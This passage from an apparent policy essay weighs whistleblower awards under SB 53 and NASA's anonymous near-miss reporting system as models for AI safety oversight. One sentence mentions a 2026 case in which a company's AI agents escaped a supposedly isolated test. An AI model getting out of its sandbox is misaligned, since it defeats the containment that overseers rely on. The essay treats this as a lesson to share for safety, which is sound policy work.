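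The finding about money applies less well to AI. Fraud is illegal and usually produces a sum that the government can recover and share, but releasing a dangerous AI model may be legal, leaving no penalty to share. Even SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would be too small to trigger an award under the SEC's rules. AI law currently offers no awards, and copying the SEC's programme into it would achieve little without much larger fines.

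An employee of an AI company might still qualify for an award under existing law. If the company misled investors about the safety of its models, she could report it to the SEC. If it sold a model to a federal agency after lying about required safety tests, she might have a case under the False Claims Act. Both routes depend on the company having deceived investors or the government, so neither would help if it was honest about a reckless decision.

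A reward scheme would also need staff. Two people sent the SEC about 12,000 tips in a year, and the agency has permanently barred some claimants for filing frivolous claims. Two people filing at that rate could overwhelm the small team that California's Department of Justice planned for SB 53.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding an instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

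The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report near misses, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, and now receives roughly 100,000 a year.

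Experienced aviation staff read each report and may call the sender. They then remove names, airlines and other identifying details, and return the part of the form with the sender's name to her as proof that she reported. NASA puts many of the anonymised reports in a public database, discusses some in a monthly newsletter, and alerts the FAA and others who can fix urgent hazards.

Pilots also get something in return. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend her licence if:

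- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification
- the FAA hasn't found her in violation in the previous five years
- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days.

A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude therefore has a good reason to report it that evening, even if she thinks nobody noticed.

It is hard to say how many accidents this has prevented, because the scheme opened to the whole country at once and flying also became safer for many other reasons, including better cockpit warning systems. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA also warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often something happens. Pilots may report altitude errors more than other problems because those are the errors they want immunity for. The case for the scheme is mostly that it finds hazards, such as a confusing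 chart or two similar call signs, before they cause a fatal accident.

Frontier AI developers also need to learn from near misses, since disasters are rare and companies are already investigating many smaller failures. A shared system might have helped in 2026, when one company could have described how its agents got out of a supposedly isolated test and another could have checked its own tests for the same weakness. SB 53 doesn't create such a system, because Cal OES has no duty to share the lessons from confidential filings with other developers.

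Anonymity would be much harder to achieve in frontier AI than in aviation. American airlines operate thousands of flights every day, so NASA can describe a crew that misread a chart without revealing which crew it was. There are so few frontier developers that an AI version of NASA's reporting system might have to publish general lessons instead of individual reports. It might also have to delay lessons that would help an attacker.

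The offer of immunity would also need to change. An AI researcher has no government licence to lose, so she mainly needs protection from her employer, which NASA's system doesn't offer. Companies might value immunity more. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California has already used the incident count that the company gave state investigators, and lawyers at other AI companies will have noticed. A promise that officials wouldn't use a voluntary report as evidence could make companies more candid, although it might also let a careless company protect itself just by reporting everything.

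Pilots who report to NASA's system get no immunity for deliberate violations, and some of the most important safety failures at AI companies may be deliberate. The system was built for unintentional mistakes. A manager who knowingly skips a test to meet a launch date is unlikely to report it, and an employee who saw it happen would still need the protection of a whistleblower law.
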